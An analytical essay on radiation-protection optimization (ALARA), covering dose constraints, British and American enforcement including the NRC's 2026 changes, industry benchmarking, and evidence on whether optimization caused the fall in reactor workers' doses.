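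If radiation were harmless below a threshold of 1 rem a year, the plant would install only 2.3 cm of shielding, enough to bring every worker down to 1 rem. The collective dose would be 10 person-rem, 18 times as high as under LNT. Doubling α or making shielding somewhat cheaper would no longer change the dose, because the threshold alone would determine it.

With a threshold above 5 rem, plants with a strong enough source would have reason to shield workers only down to the limit, so the limit would routinely bind.

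### How much of this anyone calculates

Few operators go through these steps for every decision, and ICRP never expected them to. In 1983 it called optimization "basically an intuitive process". It recommended formal calculation mainly for design, where engineers can vary the thickness of a wall and predict the result. It did not suggest calculations for daily operations, where too many things change at once. For example, a respirator reduces the radioactive material a worker breathes in but slows the job, which increases the dose from outside the body.

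ICRP soon broadened its advice beyond cost-benefit analysis. It asked a task group to report on other methods, but the group decided to cover cost-benefit analysis too. The result was ICRP's *Optimization and Decision Making in Radiological Protection* (1990, Publication 55). Some of the other methods score each option on several criteria without putting a price on every criterion.

Even large decisions about public exposure have often relied on something other than cost-benefit analysis. CEPN, a French research center on radiation protection, examined how British Nuclear Fuels had managed radioactive discharges from its Sellafield site. The company had used collective dose in cost-benefit analysis in only a few cases. It justified its decisions mainly by the dose to the most exposed group, though politics and international concern also played a part. IRPA says that cost-benefit analysis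 rarely contributes much to optimization decisions in any field.

This weakens the formula as an explanation of the low doses. Under the formula, a dose of 1% of the limit can be the economical choice, but most operators who achieved such doses probably did not use the formula to set them. They may have used judgment that approximates the calculation, copied other plants, or bought equipment that already included the shielding.

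Judgment also leaves competent engineers wide room to disagree about the best dose. In the shielding example, they could defend any thickness from 5 to 8 cm, because each has a total cost within 15% of the minimum. The dose behind the thinnest of these shields is eight times the dose behind the thickest, but all the doses are far below the limit, ranging from 0.02 to 0.16 rem per worker, or at most about 3% of it.

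In its 2026 proposal, the NRC argues that this subjectivity makes assessments too cautious and leaves room for selective or inconsistent enforcement. Specialists in radiation protection mostly accept that judgment is unavoidable. The European ALARA Network's *Optimization of Radiation Protection* (2019) describes ALARA as an obligation of means, not of results, so operators must follow a sound process, and no particular dose proves that they have. ICRP's later publications have given more weight to fairness, safety culture and the views of the people affected. Its Publication 138 defines reasonableness in terms of rational, informed and impartial decisions that respect conflicting interests, but this definition gives inspectors no number to check.

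IRPA shares part of the NRC's concern. It says many practitioners have drifted from optimizing doses toward minimizing them, and that cost considerations have become much less visible. It wants value for money to count for more and points to health services, several of which compare treatments by their cost per year of healthy life gained. It also warns against combining pessimistic assumptions, since an overestimated dose makes unnecessary protection look worthwhile.

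IRPA rejects a universal dose below which optimization should stop, because situations differ too much and people might assume that any dose above it required action. But it says nobody should automatically expect further reductions, or a formal demonstration of ALARA, at doses up to about a tenth of a limit. In the shielding example, a manager who stopped at a tenth of the limit would install 3.3 cm and leave each worker with a dose of 0.5 rem. Continuing to 6.5 cm would cost another $6,300 and avoid harm valued at about $23,100. IRPA allows for such cases, since it accepts that simple, inexpensive measures can still be reasonable at low doses, but the manager would have to look for them without being asked.

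## How the duty becomes daily numbers and how regulators enforce it

A welder in a reactor building works to a time allowance, two alarm settings on an electronic badge and perhaps an annual dose figure chosen by the employer, rather than to a value per person-rem. These numbers are usually far below the legal limit and shape the job much more directly than the limit does. Regulators have a harder task, because they must check compliance with a duty whose correct result nobody can state in advance.

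### One job at a Belgian research reactor

The European ALARA Network describes a job at BR2, a Belgian reactor that tests materials and makes medical isotopes. One of its experiments, the Callisto loop, circulates hot pressurized water to reproduce conditions inside a power reactor. After engineers installed the loop in the early 1990s, radioactive deposits built up in it and dose rates around it rose. In 2008, workers received a collective dose of 1.83 person-rem during maintenance and inspection in the room beneath the reactor.

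Staff considered cleaning the loop with chemicals. That would reduce later doses, but it would also expose the cleaning crew, create radioactive waste and possibly damage the equipment. After some tests, they went ahead in 2011. The collective dose from the cleaning was 0.55 person-rem, close to the forecast, and the most exposed person received about 0.8 mSv. Staff predicted that doses from future inspections would be four to five times lower than before. If so, a year of work like 2008's would result in about 1.4 person-rem less exposure, more than twice the dose from the cleaning.

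The job might not have been justified on cost-benefit grounds alone. At the NRC's value of $5,200 per person-rem, saving 1.4 person-rem is worth about $7,000, which would not pay for much specialist work, although the dose saving would recur.

To forecast the dose from a job, planners multiply the dose rate at each spot by the hours people will spend there, then add up the tasks. The network advises them to work out when, where and how the dose arises and who receives it, and then to look for ways to reduce it with the help of the people who will do the work. A crew may know that a pipe could stay full of water, which acts as a shield, or that a different tool would halve the cutting time. Planners also have to count the dose workers receive while installing protection such as lead shielding.

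The team at BR2 made some choices of this kind. Frequent sampling of the cleaning liquid gave better control of the chemistry, but each sample exposed the person who took it to radiation. The team also left part of the loop uncleaned because it wasn't sure the chemicals were compatible with the components there.

How much planning a job gets depends on its forecast dose. At the Cernavoda power plant in Romania, a technical committee reviews any job forecast to exceed 2 person-rem, before and after the work. American reactor operators typically begin formal planning at about 1 person-rem, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Occupational Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2005). An institution with many small uses of radiation may review types of work instead of individual jobs. Under the University of Michigan's *ALARA Program* (2020), a committee and the radiation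 safety staff examine new uses of radioactive material and the training of the people who propose them.

At American plants, the plan reaches the crew as a radiation work permit, which sets out where they may work, what they may do and when they must stop. For hazardous areas, they may also get a briefing, a maximum stay time and a dosimeter with alarms for total dose and dose rate. The NRC's *Radiological Performance* (2026), a procedure for inspecting refueling shutdowns, notes that plants commonly base the initial alarm settings on past data. They should then adjust the settings to the dose rates they measure.

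As an invented example, suppose a valve repair should take 40 minutes in a field of 60 mrem an hour. The planner forecasts a dose of 40 mrem and sets the dose alarm at 50 mrem. If the field turns out to be 90 mrem an hour, the alarm sounds after 33 minutes, when the repair is unfinished and the worker has received 1% of the annual limit. The worker leaves, and the planner has to decide whether to add shielding, send in someone else or accept a higher dose.

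For long jobs such as dismantling a reactor, the network recommends scheduled pauses at which staff compare doses with the forecast and update the plan. After a job, they enter what happened into a database for whoever plans the next one.

A close match between forecast and result, as at BR2, is reassuring, but a result far below the forecast is harder to interpret. At BR3, another Belgian reactor, a contractor removed asbestos insulation during dismantling. The forecast was 8.9 person-rem and the result was 1.9, even though the crew removed twice as much insulation as planned. The network credits close cooperation between the contractor's workers and the reactor's own staff. The work took 35 days instead of 50, but that alone would have cut the dose only to about 6.2 person-rem. The crew was also smaller than planned, and the original forecast may have been too high.

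### Constraints, action levels and design objectives

Besides the figures for a single job, several standing numbers apply below the dose limits:

| Number | Who sets it | Example | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose constraint for workers | Operator, under a regulator's supervision | 15 mSv a year at a French waste plant | Planners change the design or reconsider the constraint |
| Dose constraint for the public | Government or regulator | 0.3 mSv a year from one new source in Britain | The regulator can require changes before it issues a permit |
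| Administrative level | Employer | 2 rem a year, long used at US Department of Energy sites | A senior official must approve any further dose |
| Investigation level | Employer or government | 15 mSv a year in Britain | The employer must investigate |
| Reactor effluent objective | NRC | 3 mrem a year to the whole body from one reactor's liquid releases | The operator investigates, corrects and reports |
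| Constraint on releases to air | NRC | 10 mrem a year | The licensee reports and corrects |

ICRP's Publication 103 says that a dose constraint should not serve as a regulatory limit. If doses exceed it, the operator should ask whether protection was optimized, whether the constraint was sensible and whether more should be done. Under the European Union's 2013 directive on radiation protection, operators set the constraints for workers, but must agree on them with the employer when the workers are contractors. For the public, national authorities must ensure that the constraints on separate sources are consistent with the limit on a person's total dose.

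The European ALARA Network describes how a constraint changed the design of CENTRACO, a French plant that melts scrap metal and burns waste with low levels of radioactivity. In 1997, a cautious first estimate suggested that some workers could receive more than 20 mSv a year, the limit that France was due to adopt by 2000. The designers set a constraint of 15 mSv and decided that nobody should routinely have to wear breathing protection for more than two hours.

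A more realistic estimate then put 13 of the 78 people in the smelting and incineration plants above 15 mSv, and another 20 between 10 and 15 mSv. The designers redesigned much of the smelting plant, strengthened shielding and used robots for some tasks. In the revised forecast, nobody exceeded 15 mSv and 3 of 83 people exceeded 10 mSv. The expected collective dose for the whole site fell from 88 to 64 person-rem a year.

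The constraint required changes only for the 13 people above it. For workplaces already below 15 mSv, the designers used cost-benefit analysis, which probably explains part of the fall in the 10 to 15 mSv group. The approaching limit also contributed. France's existing limit was 50 mSv, and without the new one the designers might have seen no reason to reconsider their plans.

Legislation is one way to make a constraint act as a limit, which nobody may exceed even for a good reason. British authorities use maximum constraints of 0.3 mSv a year for a new source and 0.5 mSv for a whole site when they decide on permits for radioactive discharges. Germany's radiation protection ordinance requires operators to keep the public's dose within 0.3 mSv a year from releases to air and, separately, within 0.3 mSv a year from releases to water. A German operator can't justify exceeding either value by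 showing that a lower dose would have cost too much.

Employers can have the same effect without any law, by taking workers off radiation work whenever they reach an internal dose figure. Public opinion can also turn a number into a de facto limit. The European ALARA Network reports that people in Japan and Belarus came to regard reference levels, the planning values for contaminated areas, as a boundary between safe and dangerous, particularly where governments had written them into regulations.

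Investigation levels are less likely to harden in this way, because exceeding one only starts an inquiry. British employers must investigate when a worker's dose first passes 15 mSv in a year, or a lower level the employer has set in writing. Under a model program the NRC published for American hospitals in 1987, the radiation safety officer was to review a worker's dose if it reached 125 mrem in a quarter (a tenth of that quarter's share of the annual limit) and investigate promptly if it reached 375 mrem.

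Landauer, which supplies dosimeters, advises customers to adapt such default levels to their own workload, because staff will constantly exceed levels that are too low and never exceed levels that are too high. Landauer adds that no inspector expects the list of people above the levels to be empty.

In 1975, the NRC set numerical objectives for reactor releases in Appendix I to its reactor licensing rules. For each reactor, the main objectives for the most exposed member of the public are 3 mrem a year to the whole body from liquids and 5 mrem from gases, which together equal 8% of today's public limit. A license applicant has to show that its waste treatment system can meet the objectives, then add any further equipment that would reduce the dose to people within 50 miles at a low enough cost. Once the reactor is running, the operator has to investigate, correct the problem and report to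 the NRC if the dose from a single quarter's releases exceeds half of an annual objective.

Since 1997, other licensees, such as hospitals and laboratories, have had a constraint of 10 mrem a year on the public's dose from releases to air, excluding radon. The NRC's 2026 proposal would replace it with one of 25 mrem. Exceeding 10 mrem is not itself a violation, but the licensee must report the dose and act promptly to prevent a repeat. The constraint probably forced few reductions when it took effect, since the highest dose the EPA had found at such facilities a few years earlier was 8.0 mrem. It may still have discouraged later increases.

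### Reasonableness before a British court

A British employer can commit an offense without exceeding any of these numbers. The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017 require employers to take all necessary steps to restrict exposure "so far as is reasonably practicable". This duty applies at every dose, and courts interpret it using *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which introduced the gross disproportion test.

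In that case, a miner died when the side of an underground road collapsed on him. The Coal Board argued that it could not afford to prop up every road in its mines. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because not every road needed props. Before any accident happened, the Board had to weigh the risk on the road in question against the cost of making that road safe. The Board also had to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

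The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 imposes the same burden of proof. When an employer is prosecuted for failing to do everything reasonably practicable, section 40 requires the employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The employer has to prove this only on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than prosecutors must meet.

This rule makes a vague duty much easier to enforce. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that another $3,000 of shielding was reasonable, because the employer knows far more about the plant and its costs. Under the rule, the employer must prove that the shielding was not reasonable, so it needs records of the options it considered and why it rejected them. Dose forecasts, constraints and minutes of planning meetings can therefore serve as legal evidence as well as management tools. But an employer may keep thorough records of a poor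 decision, or buy protection of little value because that is easier to defend in court.

### What American inspectors compared

Section 20.1101(b) of the NRC's regulations requires licensees to use procedures and engineering controls, "to the extent practical", to achieve doses that are ALARA. When the NRC adopted this wording in 1991, it said it would judge whether a licensee had measures to track exposures and, if necessary, reduce them, "not whether exposures and doses represent an absolute minimum" or whether the licensee had used every possible method. The NRC kept this interpretation in 2021, when it rejected petitions to abandon the LNT model.

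At power reactors, inspectors made the duty checkable by comparing the collective dose from a job with the dose that the plant itself had planned. The NRC set out the test in 2005:

- An overrun of up to 50% was normally a minor matter.
- So was a larger overrun if the job's actual dose was below 5 person-rem, unless the plant had split up the work to avoid scrutiny.
- Above both thresholds, a failure to plan or control the work became a formal finding.

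The NRC grades findings by color, from green (the least serious) through white and yellow to red. An ALARA finding was white if the job's collective dose exceeded 25 person-rem, or if the plant had at least five dose overruns in the assessment period. But any ALARA finding was green if the plant's three-year average collective dose was below the industry median.

If a plant planned a job at 10 person-rem and recorded 16, it had overrun by 60% and could receive a finding. A second plant that planned the same job at 16 and recorded 16 had no overrun, even though the first plant's planners thought 10 was achievable. The test measured how well a plant controlled the work more than whether its plan was reasonable, and it gave plants a reason to inflate their forecasts.

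The NRC tried to counter this. In *Occupational ALARA Planning and Controls* (2019), it told inspectors to look for forecasts built up from individual tasks and checked against doses from past jobs. Inspectors were also to ask whether a plant had revised a forecast because the work had changed or to cover up poor control. Targets that a plant had set deliberately low to challenge its staff did not count as the planned dose, so the plant was not penalized for missing them. But inspectors were to judge a doubtful forecast mainly against the site's own experience, which would have made a high forecast easier to defend at a plant with a history of high doses.

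The sanctions were also mild. An ALARA failure could be rated no worse than white, while under the 2005 scheme a dose above the legal limit was normally rated at least yellow. The whole BR2 cleaning job, at 0.55 person-rem, would have been too small to lead to a finding, however badly it was planned. If optimization kept American doses low, fear of NRC findings is unlikely to have been the main reason.

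Since the summer of 2026, inspectors have done even less to enforce the duty. The NRC's *Radiation Safety* (2026), the framework for inspections from July, has no separate part on ALARA planning and states that doses within the legal limits generally demonstrate adequate protection from routine exposure. In August, the NRC's *Occupational Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2026) removed the collective dose test. Any finding that does not involve a dose above a limit is now green. The new process is also more lenient about doses above the limits, since a whole-body dose above the limit but no more than twice it is now white unless the worker received it in an area of very high radiation.

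The NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026) attributes the removal of ALARA to Executive Order 14300, President Trump's 2025 order to reform the agency. The legal duty was still in force at the time. The NRC had only proposed to repeal it, partly because it considered enforcement too subjective.

### Pressure from other plants

Until 2026, a plant's rank also affected how closely the NRC inspected it. Inspectors normally spent at least 32 hours every two years on ALARA at plants in the lowest quarter for collective dose, and up to 60 hours at plants in the highest. Managers probably care more about the industry's own comparisons.

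American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams regularly evaluate each plant, and it compares plants on measures that include collective dose. The results go to the companies' chief executives, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. A plant manager can therefore face pressure to reduce a dose that a government inspector would accept.

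The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does similar work internationally. According to the European ALARA Network, a plant asks WANO for a review, and a team of staff from other companies' plants compares the plant's practices with the best in the world. Reviewers who run such plants can tell whether a job needed six people, which a regulator may find hard to judge.

Comparisons also influence the design of new plants. When the French utility EDF designed the Flamanville 3 reactor, it started from the record of its best existing plant, an average of 44 person-rem a year over ten years. Improvements already in the design, such as less cobalt alloy in the valves and extra walls between rooms, lowered the forecast to 36. EDF then examined the tasks with the highest doses and reduced the forecast to 35.

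Unlike optimization, a ranking has no natural stopping point, because a quarter of plants will always be in the bottom quarter, however low their doses are. This may contribute to the drift from optimizing doses to minimizing them that IRPA complains about. Rankings can also mislead, because a well-managed old plant with contaminated pipes may still rank well below a new one.

The NRC is now relying on habits of this kind. When the Associated Press journalist Jennifer McDermott asked in July 2026 whether doses could creep up toward the limits without ALARA, the NRC pointed to its remaining standards and to industry practices (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, did not expect major changes at existing large reactors.

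That is plausible for reactors, where INPO would go on comparing doses and shutdown crews would still be scarce. But the industry built these practices while ALARA was a legal duty, and it is uncertain whether they would survive without it. NRC inspectors could not easily make up for the loss of that duty by using INPO's findings. Normally only the inspectors stationed at a plant read INPO's reports, and the NRC tells them to use the reports to choose what to inspect rather than to follow up on INPO's recommendations in detail. INPO and WANO also cover only nuclear power companies, so they put no pressure on the industrial radiography firms whose workers receive the highest doses in the NRC's records.

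## Whether optimization caused the fall in doses

In 1980, workers at the average American power reactor received a combined 791 person-rem, and those with a measurable dose received about 0.7 rem each, according to the NRC's *Occupational radiation exposure at commercial nuclear power reactors, 1980*. In 2024, the corresponding averages were 53 person-rem and 0.09 rem. These figures are not adjusted for people who worked at several plants.

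The NRC attributes low doses mainly to ALARA. In its 2026 proposal to drop the ALARA requirement, it wrote that workers "rarely approach even small fractions of applicable dose limits" because of operators' efforts to manage dose, generally through ALARA practices. This describes reactor workers fairly well, but not industrial radiographers, about 1 in 27 of whom reached two fifths of the limit in 2024. The NRC's explanation is an experienced regulator's judgment rather than a study's finding, since the only evidence it cites is its annual dose data, which show how low doses are but not why.

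Both sides of the American dispute assume that ALARA changed what operators did, so neither has much reason to check whether it did. The NRC complains that ALARA led operators to overspend, and the Health Physics Society defends it.

### The course of the fall

| Year | Person-rem per reactor, all types | Person-rem per boiling-water reactor | Average measurable dose (rem) | Limit for one worker |
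|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 791 | 1,134 | 0.7 | Usually 5 rem a year, but up to 12 |
| 1983 | 753 | 1,056 | 0.66 | Same |
| 1994 | 203 | 327 | 0.26 | 5 rem a year |
| 2000 | 122 | 174 | 0.17 | Same |
| 2010 | 83 | 137 | 0.12 | Same |
| 2024 | 53 | 95 | 0.09 | Same |

For most plants, NRC staff estimated the earliest collective doses by counting the people in each dose range and assuming that each had received the midpoint. This may have overstated the totals by about 10%, according to Brooks's *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors 1983*. Correcting for it would reduce the fall since 1980 from a factor of 15 to about 13 or 14.

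Between 1980 and 2024, the number of workers with a measurable dose per reactor halved and their average dose fell to about a seventh, so plants did not lower individual doses merely by spreading the same work over more people. The 1980 count, about 1,130, comes from dividing 791 person-rem by 0.7 rem, and the 2024 count was 560. The average dose of workers who moved between plants also fell. It was about 1 rem in 1980, and the NRC put it at 0.67 rem in 1990 and 0.52 rem in 1991.

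Doses have since stopped falling. According to the NRC, the average collective dose for all reactors has stayed between 52 and 65 person-rem every year since 2016. Optimization would produce such a plateau once plants had used up the cheap measures, but doses would also level off if shutdowns could hardly get any shorter.

### The limit and the legal duty came too late

Until the end of 1993, American rules normally allowed a worker 1.25 rem a quarter, or 5 rem a year. An employer who had the worker's dose history could allow 3 rem a quarter, or 12 rem a year, if the worker's lifetime total stayed within 5 rem for each year of age past 18. The flat limit of 5 rem a year took effect in January 1994 and has not changed. In 2012 the NRC's commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to start work on a lower one.

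The highest doses had almost disappeared by the time the flat limit took effect in about 1994, which suggests that the limit did not end them. According to the NRC's figures for reactors and other licensees that had to report, roughly 480 people, or 0.3% of those monitored, received more than 5 rem in 1980. The number fell to 15 in 1985 and two in 1993.

Employers may have reduced doses because they expected a stricter limit. ICRP had recommended a flat limit of 5 rem in 1977, and the NRC spent the 1980s drafting its new rules. That might explain why doses above 5 rem disappeared, but it doesn't explain well why the average worker's dose fell from 0.7 to 0.26 rem, since both figures were far below either the old or the new limit.

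The legal duty to optimize also came too late to have caused the fall. The general ALARA rule was only guidance until 1994, by which time the average dose per reactor had fallen by 74%. But utilities were already appointing ALARA staff and comparing their doses through INPO during the 1980s, so optimization in practice could have caused the fall.

### Fewer repairs after Three Mile Island

Measuring from 1980 exaggerates the improvement. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC ordered extensive changes at other plants, and crews received large doses while making them. The average dose at boiling-water reactors rose from 610 person-rem in 1978 to 1,134 in 1980. By 2024, it had fallen by a factor of about 12 from its 1980 level, but about 6 from its 1978 level.

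In *LWR Occupational Dose Data for 1995*, a memo to colleagues, NRC health physicist Hinson (1997) attributed the decline partly to the completion of most of the work that followed the accident. Another major reason, in Hinson's view, was the growing emphasis that utilities, INPO and the NRC placed on ALARA. The memo gives no estimate of how much each contributed.

Hinson's evidence for ALARA is that every plant contacted for the memo had a dedicated ALARA coordinator and kept detailed records of the dose from each job. But the memo gives job-by-job doses only for the ten sites with the highest collective doses, so the plants Hinson contacted were probably among them. If the plants with the highest doses all had coordinators, having one can't explain why other plants had lower doses. A comparison with plants that had no ALARA program might have been stronger evidence, but there may have been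 no such plants by then.

The end of the repairs can't explain the whole decline. By 1987, boiling-water reactors averaged 523 person-rem, less than before the accident. According to Hinson, most of the required changes were complete by the mid-1990s, and the average for all reactors has fallen by nearly three quarters since then.

### Shorter shutdowns

Over 85% of the collective dose at Hinson's ten sites came during shutdowns. In an earlier study, Hinson found that the average daily dose was 31 times as high during a shutdown as at other times in pressurized-water reactors, and 9 times as high in boiling-water reactors. A plant that spends less of the year shut down should therefore have a lower dose even if its radiation protection doesn't improve.

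A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. In 1980, boiling-water reactors generated 63% of the electricity they could have produced at full capacity. If they were shut down for the other 37% of the year, or 135 days, their relative dose was 230 + 9 × 135 = 1,445. In 1990 they reached 67% of capacity, and the same sum gives about 1,330, so less time shut down would have cut the dose by 8%. The actual fall was much larger:

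| Period | Share of capacity used | Fall expected from less time shut down | Actual fall in dose per boiling-water reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1990 | 63% to 67% | 8% | 62% |
| 1990–2001 | 67% to 92% | 55% | 68% |
| 2001–2024 | 92% to 95% | 15% | 31% |

Shorter shutdowns explain almost none of the fall in doses in the 1980s, but they could account for most of it in the 1990s. These estimates probably overstate the effect of shorter shutdowns, because a crew that does the same repair in half the time may receive the same dose. Days spent waiting for a part add very little dose. In 2024, American pressurized-water reactors were shut down for 25% more days than in 2023, but their collective dose rose by only 1%.

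Plants would have shortened their shutdowns even without radiation rules. A 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $1 million in electricity sales each day it is idle, assuming a price of $40 per megawatt-hour. The NRC values each person-rem avoided at $5,200, so avoiding all the dose received at an average reactor in 2024 would have been worth about $276,000. The full reduction from 791 to 53 person-rem is worth $3.8 million a year, or about four days of electricity sales.

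The two motives often favor the same purchase. Hinson recommended permanent scaffolding in high-radiation areas because it would spare crews the dose from putting scaffolding up and taking it down, and would also save time. A manager might approve it to restart the reactor sooner, and the health physicist might record it as an ALARA measure. Dose data alone can't show which motive mattered, and even the manager might not know.

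The same is true of several other improvements. Operators of boiling-water reactors add hydrogen to the cooling water to keep pipes from cracking, which avoids later repairs in radioactive areas but increases radiation near the steam lines while the reactor runs. Many plants also inject zinc, which reduces the buildup of radioactive cobalt on pipe walls. Remote tools can inspect a steam generator faster than a person can, and don't need protective clothing or a dose allowance. Working in high-dose areas is slow and expensive, so plants would have bought some of this equipment anyway.

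### New plants and closed ones

The average can also fall because the set of reactors changes. The data covered 26 boiling-water reactors in 1980 and 37 in 1990, and new plants tend to have cleaner pipes, which could have lowered the average. But adding plants can't lower the total dose, which fell from 29,472 to 15,781 person-rem over the same period.

Closures have had a modest effect too. The six pressurized-water reactors at the five sites with the highest doses in 1995 were Maine Yankee, Indian Point 2, Palisades, Haddam Neck and the two at Zion. They produced nearly 24% of that year's dose at pressurized-water reactors. All six later shut down, although Palisades's owner has been working to restart it. Without these six, the 1995 average would have been about 141 person-rem instead of 170, still more than four times the 2024 figure of 32.

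These allowances leave a substantial fall for optimization to explain, but much less than the headline comparison suggests. The clearest case is from 1978 to 1990, when the average dose per boiling-water reactor fell by 30%, from 610 to 427 person-rem, although the reactors used a smaller share of their capacity in 1990 than in 1978. Better planning and protection, along with the younger plants, probably explain this fall, since neither shorter shutdowns nor the end of the Three Mile Island repairs can. But doses varied a lot from year to year, and the fall would be much larger if measured from 1977, when the average was 828 person-rem.

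### Other workers under the same duty

Industrial radiographers have had the same dose limit and the same ALARA duty as reactor workers since 1994, but their doses have hardly fallen. Those with a measurable dose averaged 0.55 rem in 1999, 0.67 in 2001, 0.62 in 2014 and 0.50 in 2024. Over the same 25 years, the average at reactors fell by half, from 0.18 to 0.09 rem.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ALARA regulation by itself drives doses down. The comparison is imperfect because the number of radiography firms in the data fell from 132 to 51, and the remaining firms may do different work. The result is still compatible with optimization in the economic sense, because a crew at a pipeline has fewer cheap ways to reduce its dose than a power plant does. Radiography firms also have no equivalent of INPO, and they don't save a million dollars a day by finishing a job sooner,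 as a power plant can.

Doses fell much more at fuel plants. The total dose from radioactive material inside workers' bodies, nearly all of it at fuel plants, dropped from 1,170 person-rem in 1994 to 103 in 2024. One Westinghouse plant in South Carolina accounted for 511 person-rem in 2001 and 37 in 2024. Some of the industry's fall may be due to changes in how doses are calculated rather than workers inhaling less. The NRC has allowed some licensees to use newer methods of calculating the dose from inhaled material, and for insoluble uranium these can give a much lower dose for the same intake.

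### Countries with a lower limit

American pressurized-water reactors averaged a lower collective dose than those abroad in 2024, 32 person-rem against 50, even though idle plants pulled the foreign average down. Most other countries in the ISOE database follow ICRP's lower dose limit, so if the limit were the main influence on doses, the American average should be higher. Boiling-water reactors can't be compared this way because Japan's idle plants distort the figures.

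The comparison shows that a high limit can coexist with low collective doses. But the countries differ in more than their limits, so we can't conclude that American doses would stay the same under a different limit. American reactors typically refuel every 18 or 24 months, while many European ones refuel every year, and plants that refuel less often have fewer shutdowns during which workers can be exposed. Reactor designs, plant ages and the amount of repair work also differ.

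The limits American and French workers face in practice may also be closer than the legal ones because, as the NRC notes, some American operators set lower administrative limits. A plant that stops people at 2 rem restricts its workers about as much as French law does.

Individual doses are more informative than collective ones here. The legal limit is 5 rem, but only 17 American reactor workers reached 2 rem in 2024. Something other than that limit is keeping nearly all of them below 2 rem. It could be optimization, internal limits or a lack of work in high-dose areas, and the international figures don't make any one of these more likely than the others.

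### Patients, who have no dose limit

Medical imaging is a different kind of test, because patients have no dose limit that could explain a fall in their doses. The main tool for optimizing these doses is the diagnostic reference level, a term ICRP introduced in 1996. Each hospital measures the dose from a particular examination in a sample of patients and reports the median. A national body usually sets the reference level at the 75th percentile of these medians, so about a quarter of hospitals start out above it. A hospital above the level should find out why and either reduce its doses or justify them.

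The reference level does not apply to individual patients. A large patient may need more radiation than a small one for an equally clear image, and a dose that is too low can make a scan useless. A hospital with a modern machine may also be below the level and still use twice the dose it needs.

Britain has used national reference doses since around 1990 and has revised them about every five years. In the Health Protection Agency's 2005 review of X-ray doses, Hart, Hillier and Wall found that the reference doses were 16% lower than in the previous review and typically less than half the original values from a mid-1980s survey.

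Doses can therefore fall a long way without a limit. It is less certain that the reference levels caused the fall, because equipment improved at the same time. Rare-earth screens alone might account for much of the British reduction, given ICRP's estimate of how much they could reduce doses. Reference levels may have persuaded slower hospitals to buy such equipment, but some would have bought it anyway when their old machines wore out.

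Doses still differ widely between hospitals. Smith-Bindman, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *International variation in radiation dose for computed tomography examinations*, compared 2 million CT scans from 151 institutions in seven countries. CT scans, which combine many X-ray measurements into cross-sectional images, deliver a much higher dose than a single X-ray. After adjustment for differences between patients, the average dose from an abdominal scan ranged from 7.0 mSv in one country to 25.7 mSv in another. Most of this variation came from the settings that staff chose, and little came from the make and model of the scanner.

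This nearly fourfold spread arose without a limit, but wide variation between institutions seems to be common under optimization even with one. American pressurized-water reactors have a limit, and from 2022 to 2024 their average collective doses differed by a factor of more than four between the lowest and highest sites. The two measures aren't equivalent, since the scan figures are average doses per scan and the reactor figures are totals for a workforce.

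Lowering the dose per scan also doesn't limit the number of scans. The average American's yearly dose from medicine rose from about 0.5 mSv in the early 1980s to about 3 mSv in 2006, mainly because doctors ordered far more CT and nuclear medicine examinations. Many of those examinations were worthwhile, so the increase isn't a failure in itself. But the decision to order an examination falls under justification, so better scanner settings could not have prevented the increase.

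In a randomized trial published in 2020, Smith-Bindman and colleagues tested optimization directly at 100 imaging facilities in six countries. The facilities first received reports comparing their CT doses with those of others, and later received specific suggestions for reducing them, along with training and a chance to share methods. The reports alone had little effect, but the fuller program reduced the proportion of scans with unusually high doses. Staff who learned that their doses were high apparently still needed someone to tell them which settings to change.

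## What the limits still do

The legal limit still appears to constrain some plant work, even if planning, shorter shutdowns and the price of idle reactors explain most of the fall in doses. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC wrote that operators occasionally have a job, usually during maintenance, that would take workers past the annual limit. They then add shielding or bring in more people, which can make the job slower and more expensive than the NRC thinks the risk warrants. If the NRC is right, the limit binds in these cases, because operators are spending money that optimization alone would not require.

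The NRC doesn't count such jobs. They are probably rare at reactors, where very few people reach even 2 rem, but dose records are a poor way to find them, because if an operator brings in enough extra workers, each receives a moderate dose and nobody comes near the limit.

### More workers and more dose

Sharing a job among more people lowers each person's dose but doesn't lower the total, and it can raise it. In an invented example, a repair takes one hour of work in a field of 12 rem an hour. Each worker also spends two minutes in the same field getting in and out, which adds 0.4 rem. The workers receive no other dose that year.

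| Maximum dose per person | Workers needed | Dose per worker (rem) | Collective dose (person-rem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| 5 rem | 3 | 4.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 rem | 8 | 1.9 | 15.2 |
| 1 rem | 20 | 1.0 | 20.0 |

With the extra two minutes for getting in and out, cutting the maximum from 5 rem to 1 rem reduces each worker's dose by about three quarters but raises the collective dose by half. Under the LNT model, the expected number of cancers also rises by half. If getting in and out took no time, the collective dose would be 12 person-rem in every row. Managers at a real plant would probably try shielding or a remote tool before sending in 20 people, and a stricter limit could then lower the collective dose too.

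A limit can therefore bind without the collective dose showing it. In this example, raising the maximum would raise individual doses but lower the total. Stricter limits abroad could be one reason foreign pressurized-water reactors average a higher collective dose than American ones, although more frequent refueling is a likelier reason.

### Protecting the most exposed person

The first row of the table has the lowest collective dose, so a planner who cared only about the total would send one person to do the whole repair. By ICRP's estimate, that hour of work would raise the person's risk of fatal cancer by about 1 in 200. Splitting the job among three people adds 0.8 person-rem, which the NRC's method values at about $4,200. Most people would probably think that worth paying to avoid putting the whole risk on one colleague, but the basic cost-benefit calculation doesn't account for fairness.

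ICRP's optional extra weight on high individual doses can make optimization fairer. But a manager anxious to restart a reactor might choose a small weight, whereas a legal limit leaves the manager no such discretion.

Someone who wants to minimize total harm could object that the limit makes more people ill on average. The objection is serious for very strict limits, since the 1 rem maximum adds 7.6 person-rem to the total dose. It is much weaker at 5 rem, where the total dose rises by only 6%.

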